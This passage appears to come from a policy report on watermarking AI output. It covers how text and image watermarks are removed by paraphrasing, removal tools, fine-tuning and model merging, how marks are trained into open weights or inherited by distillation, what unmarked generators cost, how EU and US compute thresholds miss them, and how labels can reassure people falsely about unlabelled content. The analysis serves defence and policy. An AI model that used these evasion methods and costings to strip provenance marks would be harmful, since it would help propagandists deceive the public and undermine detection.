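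The 10.5% understates what a determined adversary could achieve, because it averages in methods that almost never worked, and an adversary would choose the best one available. After human review, the best success rates against the three watermarks were 18%, 23% and 49%. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, so this obstacle has probably shrunk since. The human evidence is also limited, because reviewers checked at most 20 texts for each combination of method and watermark.

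Ordinary rewording can be more effective than this slow drift. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model paraphrase text that carried their own watermark. They could normally detect the watermark about 92% of the time, but this fell to 32% after one round of paraphrasing and 17% after three.

Harel-Canada and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the attacker is much weaker than the watermarked model, since an equally capable attacker could ignore the marked text and write a fresh answer. Adversaries who run their own models can often do this. They need to strip marks only when a hosted model produces something their own model cannot, which is seldom the case for short political posts or rewritten news stories.

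### Traces that removal leaves in images

The proof applies to images as well as text, so no provider can promise the "permanent" mark that California's law mentions as one option. The law's alternative, a mark that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, is more realistic, and recent work on images offers defenders some help.

Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that researchers have judged removal tools by the wrong standard. An adversary who removes a picture's watermark wants the picture to pass as ordinary, but it won't if the tool leaves traces of its own. Ateniese also worked on the impossibility proof.

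Researchers ran six recent removal tools and trained a separate forensic detector on the output of each. At a setting meant to flag 1% of ordinary images, each detector caught at least 99% of the processed ones. A single detector for all six tools caught 97.6%. The researchers also examined 150 pictures from each of five tools, counting a removal as successful only if the watermark was gone, the picture had stayed close to the original, and the detector found nothing. One of the 750 pictures met all three conditions.

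These results depend on the defender having samples from the removal tool. Goonatilake and Ateniese do not claim that their detectors would work on tools they were not trained on, and an intelligence service that built its own tool would not share samples. They also show that, under idealised conditions, a tool could remove a watermark without leaving any trace, so the traces reflect the current state of the tools.

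Defenders would also have to keep retraining their detectors. When Goonatilake and Ateniese altered one tool's output to fool its detector, 99.97% of the pictures got past it, but a newly trained detector perfectly distinguished the altered pictures from ordinary ones.

The trace a removal tool leaves is most useful when an analyst already suspects a picture. On a platform where fewer than one image in 100 has been through such a tool, most of the detector's flags would be wrong. Even a correct flag would show only that somebody had run a removal tool, not whose AI made the picture or whether it had ever carried a mark.

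### How developers train a mark into open weights

Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone who runs a downloaded language model can skip the step in which a hosted service adjusts the probabilities of the next word to watermark text. A downloaded copy keeps the mark only if its weights produce the adjusted probabilities.

The usual way to achieve this takes two copies of the model. One copy, called the teacher, applies the watermark rule. The developer trains the other, the student, until its own probabilities match the teacher's. In the earlier example, the model gave "big" and "large" 50% each, and the watermark raised "large" to 88%. Training measures the gap between the two copies with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each word, it takes the teacher's probability and multiplies it by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then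 adds up the results:

0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.50) + 0.12 × ln(0.12 / 0.50) ≈ 0.33.

Each training step changes the weights slightly to shrink this number. It falls to 0.02 when the student gives "large" a probability of 80%, and to zero at 88%. The developer then publishes the student and keeps the teacher private. Anyone who runs the student in the ordinary way gets marked text.

The student learns the rule imperfectly. Xue and colleagues measured how often a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The figure was 0.99 for a teacher but 0.84 for its student. When the rule depended on the two preceding words instead of one, a student reached only 0.54, even with a strong watermark. Their method, OpenMark, trains the rule and the model together to make the rule learnable.

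te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, use a feature of mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. The developer trains a few secretly chosen experts to favour certain words and leaves the other experts alone. In one Qwen model, the developer would choose three experts out of 1,020 candidates. To test a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model, finds the places where the secret experts would have been active, and counts the favoured words there.

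The WoE method was designed for companies whose weights have been stolen. But someone who downloads a marked model is in much the same position as a thief, since both have the marked weights and neither has the key or the unmarked original. Across eight models, WoE detected an average of 92.5% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate and lowered the models' benchmark accuracy by 0.4%.

### What fine-tuning and merging do to the mark

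Fine-tuning weakens these marks even if the user doesn't know they are there. Xue and colleagues showed why by fine-tuning a marked model on three kinds of text. Ordinary text, which contains favoured and unfavoured words in their natural proportions, made the watermark very hard to detect. Text with mostly unfavoured words also made it substantially harder to detect, while text with the same watermark preserved it. If a newspaper's archive uses "big" as often as "large", a model fine-tuned on it learns to do the same, and its share of favoured words drifts from 88% back towards 50%.

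The table shows how much of the mark remained in recent tests. The figures for the standard teacher-and-student method come from *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026).

| Method and model | False positive rate | Detected before fine-tuning | Detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B | 5% | 99% | 70% after 300 steps, 37% after 1,500 |
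| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B | 1% | 92% | 43% after 300 steps, 17% after 1,500 |
| WoE, mixture-of-experts models | 1% | 92.5% on average | 60.4–65.5% after 1,000 steps |
| Standard method, Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | About 98% | 15–25% in the subject or language of the new data, 28–40% elsewhere |

The two OpenMark rows describe the same model and fine-tuning at different false positive rates. At 5%, the detector has a lower threshold than at 1%, so it catches more marked texts but also flags five times as many unmarked ones. At 1%, OpenMark's detection rate was 22% after 900 steps and 18% after 1,200, so it was probably about 20% after 1,000 steps, roughly a third of WoE's 60% to 66%. Comparing WoE's figure with OpenMark's 70% at the 5% rate would make OpenMark look at least as durable.

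Even that comparison is rough. A step is one update of the weights, and its size depends on the learning rate and the amount of data in each step, which the researchers choose. The two teams also used different model architectures, different detectors, and different kinds of innocent text to set their thresholds. A fair comparison would put both marks into the same model, fine-tune the copies on the same data, and test texts of equal length.

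Merging models is another common way to weaken a mark by accident. Scharff and colleagues count over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. When Xue and colleagues merged an OpenMark model in equal parts with its unmarked original, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 92% to 28%.

Scharff and colleagues simulate a merge at every training step to teach the model to keep its mark after merging. With one common merging method, this improved detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. A developer can also help protect the mark by never publishing the unmarked original, since users can then merge the model only with its marked descendants or with unrelated models.

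### Why a faded mark can still expose a network

A 17% detection rate is nearly useless for a single article, but covert networks publish many articles, and investigators can test them together. Suppose an operation fine-tunes a marked model until the developer can detect only 17% of its texts at a 1% false positive rate, and then publishes 100 articles. The detector would flag about 17 of them, compared with about one in 100 articles by unrelated human writers. The probability that it would flag 17 of the human articles by chance is practically zero.

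This works only if analysts have already established by other means that the articles belong together. They must also confirm that the detector flags only 1% of similar genuine articles, because translated or formulaic writing could trigger it more often. The developer has to cooperate too, since it holds the key.

A network the size of CopyCop, which has 300 websites, would supply more than enough text. But CopyCop probably ran Llama 3, which does not appear to carry a mark. Operators can choose unmarked models, and those already published will remain available however durable new marks become. The EU's Code of Practice only encourages developers to mark their weights, so future models may lack marks too.

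### Marks in image generators

Many image generators have two main parts. One produces a compressed version of the picture, and the other, the decoder, turns it into pixels. Rebuffi and colleagues used a method they call DistSeal to train a 64-bit mark into each part in turn, and found that the marks in the two parts have opposite weaknesses.

Fine-tuning weakens a mark in the first part. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned two marked generators on 50 unmarked images. Before fine-tuning, their detector read 99.5% and 94.9% of the bits correctly in unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 82% and 76% after 2,500 gentle steps, and to 70% and 65% after the same number of more aggressive steps.

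Guessing would get half the bits right, so 50% accuracy means the mark is gone. At 70%, the detector reads about 45 of the 64 bits correctly, and about one unmarked picture in 1,300 would match that well by chance. At 65%, or 42 bits, about one in 120 would. The average picture would therefore still be detectable at a 1% false positive rate, but many pictures would fall below the average.

A mark in the decoder doesn't fade when somebody fine-tunes the first part of the generator, but it disappears if the user replaces the decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the first part when an unmarked decoder is already public. If a developer releases a new generator and publishes only a marked version of its decoder, marking the decoder is more likely to work, at least against users who aren't trying to remove the mark.

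### How a model inherits a mark from its training data

A model can also acquire a mark without its developer's knowledge, by training on marked output. Researchers call watermarks that spread this way radioactive. As in the deliberate method, the marked text uses favoured words unusually often, so a model that trains on it learns to favour them too. The company whose model wrote the original text can then use its own key to look for the mark in the new model's output.

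To test a suspect model, the company collects a large amount of its output, preferably from new prompts that contain no marked text. It counts the favoured words across the whole collection and does the same for models that cannot have trained on marked text. If only the suspect model uses the favoured words unusually often, it has probably inherited the mark.

te Lintelo and colleagues tested inheritance by training an ordinary language model on the output of a marked mixture-of-experts model. They still detected the mark in 79.2% to 81.1% of texts. This is higher than the rate after fine-tuning, which fits the experiment by Xue and colleagues, since training on marked text reinforces a mark and training on ordinary text wears it away.

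Whether an image generator picks up a watermark from its training images depends on the kind of mark. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) marked images from Infinity, a generator that builds an image bit by bit, by making some bit sequences more common than others. Other generators trained or fine-tuned on those images reproduced the mark. According to earlier research they cite, existing watermarks for diffusion models, the most familiar type of image generator, are not passed on this way.

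A company that trains on another's output usually mixes it with other data, which dilutes the mark. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a model trained entirely on marked text uses a surplus e of favoured words, and that the surplus shrinks in proportion to d, the marked share of the training data. By the same reasoning as in the formula for z, the number of tokens T needed to reach a given z is

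T = g (1 − g) × (z / (d × e))²,

where g is the favoured fraction of the vocabulary. With g = 0.5, a surplus of 20 percentage points and a threshold of z = 4, the numbers are:

| Marked share of the training data | Surplus of favoured words | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 100 |
| 5% | 1 point | 40,000 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 100 million |

Halving the marked share quadruples the amount of text required. A company that can download the suspect model, or buy access to it, can easily generate a million tokens. An investigator working only from published propaganda might have 100 articles of 500 tokens each. That would be enough at a marked share of 5%, but far too little at 1%.

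The real limits are probably tighter than those in the table. The surplus may not shrink in proportion, and words in real prose are not independent. When the surplus is a fraction of a point, even a slight imbalance in how people use the favoured words could hide or imitate it. The tester has to correct for this by comparing the result with results from other models and from unused keys.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

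Inherited marks matter for propaganda because some models that operators can download may have learned from marked hosted models. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven AI developers based in China of covertly training on Claude's answers. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and it is common and legitimate when that model's owner permits it. Anthropic says the developers got around its ban on Chinese users with thousands of fake accounts, or bought saved conversations from resellers.

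| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no totals for them. It says Alibaba used the answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training.

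Three US security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique.

Alibaba and DeepSeek publish model weights that anyone can download. OpenAI exposed a Chinese police official's campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and that official had reported experiments with models from both companies. If Claude's answers had carried a watermark that passes to models trained on them, it might now be present in propaganda generated on machines that no American company can monitor. But the accounts Anthropic describes sent their requests between March and July, and Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text only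 in August, so most of the answers they harvested had no mark to pass on.

Text harvested in future would be marked, but a model trained on it is still unlikely to inherit a strong mark. The campaigns mainly sought code, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks, and a model writing code has fewer free choices in which to hide a mark. Claude's watermark also depends on several preceding words, and Xue and colleagues found that a student model has trouble learning even a rule that depends on two.

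The dilution would depend on how the developer used the answers. If we assume, for illustration, that each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, or about 1% of a hypothetical 15-trillion-token training set. But Anthropic says Alibaba turned the transcripts into fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller, so the marked share could be much higher. A developer that expected to be tested could also reword the answers before training on them.

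Even a clear positive result would not establish which model wrote the text. Anthropic's detector would find Claude's mark in text written by a Qwen model, and a journalist might wrongly conclude that the propagandist had used Claude. Anthropic could check the text against its records, if it still had them. The confusion would matter less to a fact-checker who only wants to know whether the text is synthetic, because it would be synthetic either way.

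A watermark would not have prevented any of the alleged copying. Anthropic's listed defences are software that recognises extraction attempts, identity checks on suspicious accounts, bans, and measures that hide or summarise Claude's reasoning, but not watermarks. A watermark would be useful afterwards, as evidence once a suspect model is on the market.

### A model trained from scratch on unmarked data

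No watermarking technique works against an adversary who trains a model from scratch on unmarked data, because nobody else has had a chance to put a mark in the model.

Unmarked data is easy to find. Few AI providers marked text before 2026, and a state also has its own archives, broadcasts and news agencies. An adversary who collected recent web pages would take in some marked text by accident, but each company uses its own key, so only a small share would carry any one company's mark. By the calculation above, a share of 0.1% would require 100 million tokens, or 200,000 articles of 500 tokens each, all known to come from the same model.

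## What an unmarked generator costs, and whether compute thresholds would notice it

An adversary who trains a model on unmarked data escapes every watermark but has to pay for the computing. Sceptics argue that the cost of the cheapest way to generate unmarked content limits what a marking mandate can achieve. Rough estimates from published budgets are mostly low. Running a downloaded model costs cents per item, or about a dollar for a video clip. Fine-tuning usually costs less than $5,000, and training from scratch starts at a few thousand dollars.

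The estimates below assume that one data-centre GPU, the type of processor that trains and runs most AI models, costs $2 to $4 an hour. HPC-AI Tech assumed $2 an hour for an Nvidia H200 when it estimated the cost of its video generator in *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025). According to *What Does the Model See?* (2026), Amazon charges $3.43 an hour for an older A100 and Microsoft charges $3.67.

### Running a downloaded model

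Generating text takes the least equipment. Willison (2025) reports a developer's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studio desktop computers, which cost roughly $9,500 each at launch. Together they produced about 15 tokens a second, enough to write about 1,850 articles of 700 tokens a day, or about six for each of CopyCop's 300 websites.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports 1.75 seconds per image on one A100, so a thousand images cost about $1.70 at Amazon's rate. Some generators also run at home, such as the fast version of Alibaba's Z-Image, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Voice clips are about as cheap. *BanglaBox* (2026) adapted a voice-cloning model to Bangla and generated roughly 4,100 test clips in 4.5 hours on one H100, at less than half a cent each.

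Video takes much more computing. In *CollabVR* (2026), a version of Alibaba's open-weight Wan2.2 took 980 seconds on an A100 to make 17.8 seconds of video, which cost about 93 cents. Google charges $2.67 for the same length from its hosted Veo 3.1 Fast. The open model's video was only 480p, so the two products are not equivalent. Generating 3,201 such clips with the open model, as many as the "Stolen Faces" network posted, would cost about $3,000.

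A group that wants to keep its work off rented machines can buy workstation cards instead. *What-If World* (2026) used four of them to make 2,552 clips in about two weeks, at 20 to 40 minutes a clip. Smaller models need less memory. *MiraBench* (2026) reports about 65 GB for the large version of Wan2.1 and 12 GB for the small one.

The leading open video model, MiniMax H3, needs more than one GPU. vLLM's *MiniMax H3* lists component sizes that add up to about 128 GB for one of the model's two generators and the parts they share. Two A100s with 80 GB each could hold that, and would cost about $7 an hour to rent from Amazon. The weights are free. *Machine Learning Research*, a news page from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the licence carries unusual restrictions, but these will not deter a covert operator.

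None of these prices includes labour. Somebody has to install the software, write the prompts and throw out the failures. Without that work the output can be garbled, as CopyCop's articles were. For an organised group, the extra burden of leaving a hosted service is therefore mostly skill and attention.

### Fine-tuning

Small adaptations can cost about $100 or less in GPU time. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) reports adapting FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, to a new visual domain in an estimated 14 to 21 hours on one workstation GPU, or $28 to $84 at the assumed rates. The Bangla voice model took 28 hours on one H100, or $56 to $112. The whole project, including abandoned variants and tests, used about 180 hours.

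Removing a large model's refusals costs more. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that the computing costs a few thousand dollars for the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An operator can avoid that expense by downloading a version that somebody else has altered, as CopyCop apparently did.

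HPC-AI Tech built the video generator Open-Sora 2.0 for $199,600 by further training FLUX, Black Forest Labs' still-image model. Training at the final resolution is 40 times slower, so the company started with 70 million low-resolution clips, from which the model could learn how things move. It then used a filtered set of 10 million clips and finished with 5 million at high resolution. The work took 4,160 GPU-days on up to 224 GPUs at once. The $199,600 covers one successful run and excludes salaries, data and the cost of developing FLUX.

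### Training from scratch

A small team can afford to train a voice generator. *PoDAR* (2026) reports training its audio compressor for a day and its generator for a week on four H200s, or 768 GPU-hours in all. *GEPARD* (2026) describes a smaller run of about 90 hours on four GPUs. The resulting model produced intelligible speech, but it could not clone a voice absent from its training data and tended to substitute a similar voice from that data. This may not stop an adversary who wants to imitate one minister, since hours of the minister's speeches are usually public and can be added to the training data.

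Budgets for image generators vary widely. *Know, then Draw* (2026) gives a budget of about 6,600 H100-hours, or $13,000 to $26,000. *Z-Image* (2025) reports using 314,000 hours on a similar chip, the H800, and spending just under $630,000 on the entire project. For video, the survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) estimates $2 million to $3 million for Seaweed-7B, a research model that can compete with leading systems, and $60 million to $80 million for Nvidia's Cosmos, which simulates physical environments for robots. For text, Willison quotes a CNBC report in which an unnamed source put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million.

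| | Running it | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Two desktop computers for 1,850 articles a day | A few thousand dollars to remove refusals | $4.6 million (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| Images | $1.70 per thousand | $28–84 | $13,000–26,000 (*Know, then Draw*); under $630,000 (Z-Image) |
| Voice | Under half a cent per clip | $56–112 | $1,500–3,100 (*PoDAR*) |
| Video | About 5 cents a second | $199,600 to turn an image model into a video model (Open-Sora 2.0) | $2–3 million (Seaweed-7B) |

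Every figure in the table is small for a government. Private contractors could afford to run or fine-tune a model in any of the four media, but would probably need a sponsor to train a good text or video model.

### How close the results come to hosted systems

A generator trained on a small budget soon looks dated. When Open-Sora 2.0 came out in March 2025, people compared its videos with those of leading rivals, including the hosted model Luma Ray2, on 100 prompts. It beat them on at least two of three criteria (visual quality, motion and faithfulness to the prompt). On 1 December 2026, Luma Ray2 ranked 49th of 51 on the video leaderboard of Arena (2026), where people vote between two outputs without knowing which model made each.

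Downloading gets an adversary much closer to the best. MiniMax H3 has a rating of 1,456 on the same leaderboard, against 1,541 for the leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. On the scale that such rankings normally use, a model rated d points above another should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d = 85, Google's model should win about 62% of the time. Arena's description of H3 as reaching 95% of the leader's score means little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Comparing H3 with older hosted models is more informative. It scores 88 points above Sora 2 Pro, so voters should prefer it in about 62% of pairings. Anyone can now download a better video generator than the Sora 2 family, which was used to make the fake Ukrainian war videos.

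H3 is unusually strong for an open video model. In *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, Artificial Analysis' ranking of downloadable models, the next independent family is Lightricks' LTX-2.5, which trails H3 by 220 points and would win about 22% of votes against it. If MiniMax had kept H3 private, the best open model would be noticeably worse.

The gap is wider for images. On 29 November, the best open model in Arena's art category, Qwen-Image-2.1, had about 1,220 points. OpenAI's leading model had 1,422, so Qwen would win about a quarter of votes between the two. But art scores are a poor measure of how convincing a faked news photograph would be, and voters comparing two pictures side by side are much harder to satisfy than someone scrolling past one.

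For text, the research group Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October and about seven months on a test of reading furniture-assembly photographs. Rewriting a news story is far less demanding than these tests, so the lag hardly matters for most propaganda.

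### How far open weights have spread

The strongest open text models are Chinese. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) singles out Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as capable of much of the coding work that companies buy from Anthropic. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), cumulative downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American models by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead in March 2026. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of a year's downloads from its site at 41%.

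Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for much of this. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, cites Hugging Face's count of about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba also claims more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms, which Fortune (2026) describes as a six-month figure and CCPIT as a cumulative total. Downloads can overstate the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times. Alibaba's count of more than 300,000 derivatives is more relevant here, because each derivative is a modified copy that another party controls.

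The House committees tried to find out who uses Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and had trouble even with companies that cooperated. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their spending is a poor guide to their use.

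The committees are concerned about dependence on China. They compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, but point out that a technician can find a radio on a mast, while a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include a list of AI components for each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. With such rules, the government would learn more about American suppliers, but nothing about a propagandist in Moscow who had downloaded the same model.

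### What a compute threshold counts

Since nobody can track the copies, a regulator might try to detect the training instead. The existing tool for this is the compute threshold, which attaches legal duties to a model once its training has used a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications of two decimal numbers. The EU's total covers everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines have an annex on the count.

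A simple way to estimate the total is from the hardware:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that training achieves, since processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose that a group runs 200 GPUs for 30 days, that each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that utilisation is 30%. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

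200 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The EU AI Act's main threshold is 10^25, about 64 times higher. The group would need more than five years to reach it with the same machines. It would have spent $288,000 to $576,000 in the first month.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold dates from 2023, when the strongest public model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold.

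American rules set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that figure, which was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and so applied to the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure to decide which developers have safety duties under the law.

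The EU also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models. The Commission raised it from an initial proposal of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset, and the model must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers can skip most of the documentation. None of these duties concerns marking outputs. Both EU thresholds apply today. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but those whose models were already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply.

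### Real generators on the same scale

The H100, H200 and H800 all peak at roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at 30% utilisation each GPU-hour adds about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. This rate converts the published GPU-hour budgets into FLOP, the unit the law uses. The figures for the text models are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | GPU-hours | Approximate FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice generator in *PoDAR* | 768 | 8 × 10^20 | 12,000 times below |
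| Image generator in *Know, then Draw* | 6,600 | 7 × 10^21 | 1,400 times below |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (video) | 99,840 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 93 times below |
| Z-Image | 314,000 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 30 times below |
| Seaweed-7B (video) | About 600,000 | 6.5 × 10^23 | 15 times below |
| Kimi K2.5 (text, open-weight) | – | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 times below |
| Nvidia Cosmos (video) | About 20 million | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2 times above |
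| GPT-5 (text, hosted) | – | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 times above |

Raising the assumed utilisation to 60% would only double the converted figures, and no image or voice model would come near 10^25. Open-Sora 2.0 is close enough to the lower EU threshold that assuming 25% utilisation would put it below.

Text models are much closer to the main threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b all lie between 4 and 5 × 10^24 operations, and newer releases may have crossed it. CopyCop probably uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is well short of the threshold. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, and the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 7 × 10^23.

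A compute threshold also depends on developers reporting their own training runs to the Commission, and a state that trains a propaganda model in secret will not do so. Cloud companies could notice a large customer, but the American proposal to make them check and report foreign customers has stalled.

### Lowering the threshold, and why fine-tuning escapes it

The EU would have to cut the systemic-risk threshold a hundredfold, to 10^23, to cover Open-Sora 2.0 or Z-Image. In 2025, according to the technology news site The Stack, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and 126 more that might be. Developers would then have to assess risks and report incidents for all of these models, including those that have little in common with a propaganda tool. The image model in *Know, then Draw* would still fall below the threshold, and even below the abandoned figure of 10^22.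 Covering the voice generator would require a threshold below 10^21, a level four GPUs reach in ten days.

Political pressure runs the other way. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25, and that experts and EU governments wanted the 2023 figure updated, but the Commission had not committed to an update. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve (European Commission, *Article 51*).

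Fine-tuning escapes the compute threshold because the Commission gives somebody who adapts a general-purpose model a provider's duties for it only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GLM-4.7, which Epoch AI puts at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is about 1.5 × 10^24. A budget of $3,000 buys at most 1,500 GPU-hours, or 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 900 times too little. The Commission set the bar high so that thousands of small companies could adapt models without the paperwork. The duty to mark the modified system's output is separate and still applies.

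### Thresholds and the dangers they were meant for

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly object that the thresholds were not designed to find fake videos. The EU's threshold is meant to identify models at the forefront of general capability, whose failures or misuse could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. A generator that makes convincing clips of burning ships is not such a model, so the threshold's failure to catch it is not a defect.

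The objection limits what governments can expect from these laws against adversaries who run or train their own models. If the Commission counted marking among the safety measures for models with systemic risk, some open-weight developers might have to build a watermark into their weights. Of the image, voice and video generators in the table, only Cosmos would qualify as a model with systemic risk, and it simulates robot environments, which is of little use to a propagandist.

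Compute is also an imperfect guide to the dangers that the thresholds do target. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's combined index of model capability and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute, and only GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5 came out five months after GPT-5, and later developers can borrow earlier developers' methods and, as the distillation allegations suggest, train on their models' outputs.

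The Act partly remedies this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It could designate an open text model that had caught up with those models. A competent video generator trained for a few hundred thousand dollars would be much harder to fit under the definition.

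## Whether marking some content makes people trust the rest

A marking mandate may make unmarked content from an adversary's own generator more convincing. People who get used to seeing marks on synthetic pictures may assume that a picture without one is real. First Draft, a nonprofit that studied misinformation, raised this worry about false assurance early in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, which called the problem an "implied un-manipulated effect".

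### When a missing mark is informative

Suppose that 30 of every 100 items in an ordinary feed are synthetic, and that 24 of those 30 carry a mark that software detects. Of the 76 unmarked items, 6 are synthetic, or about 8%, so a viewer is right to trust unmarked items a little more than before.

Now suppose a viewer looks at 100 battle clips posted by unknown accounts. Again 30 are synthetic, but all 30 come from adversaries who run their own models. None carries a mark, so an unmarked clip still has a 30% chance of being synthetic. A viewer who applies the 8% from the ordinary feed to these clips is falsely reassured.

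In general, if p is the synthetic share of the items and c is the share of synthetic items with a detectable mark,

chance that an unmarked item is synthetic = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

If half of the synthetic battle clips came from hosted models and 80% of those had detectable marks, c would be 40% and the chance would be about 20%.

Better marking of ordinary content makes the mistake worse. If c rose to 95% in the ordinary feed, only 2% of its unmarked items would be synthetic, but 30% of the battle clips still would be. Experience would not correct the mistake, because most people see few contested clips. With c at 80%, a feed of 900 ordinary items and 100 battle clips would have 784 unmarked items, of which 84, or about 11%, would be synthetic. A viewer who estimated 11% would be right about the feed as a whole but would underestimate the risk for the battle clips by almost a factor of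 three.

### Warnings on some false headlines

Before AI labels were common, psychologists had already studied whether people reason this way. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) looked at the warnings that Facebook attached to false news stories after the 2016 US election. A reader who sees a headline without a warning doesn't know whether fact-checkers approved it or never looked at it. As long as approval is possible, the reader should, under Bayes' rule, believe the headline somewhat more than if there were no warnings at all.

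In a 2017 experiment, 5,271 Americans saw 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 for accuracy in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, the marked false headlines scored 0.187 and the unmarked ones scored 0.229. The unmarked false headlines gained about a quarter as much credibility as the marked ones lost.

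In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a red "FALSE" stamp that was harder to miss. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When 12 of the 16 false headlines had a stamp, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the other four. The instructions said that unchecked headlines would have no stamp, yet 38% of this group later said they thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check.

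Participants had some reason to trust unstamped headlines more. Each saw 16 true headlines and 16 false ones. Stamping 12 of the false ones left 16 true and four false headlines unstamped, so the chance that an unstamped headline was false fell from 50% to 20%. The four false ones benefited from a sensible inference about the group, as an adversary's unmarked clips would.

### What AI labels do to unlabelled pictures

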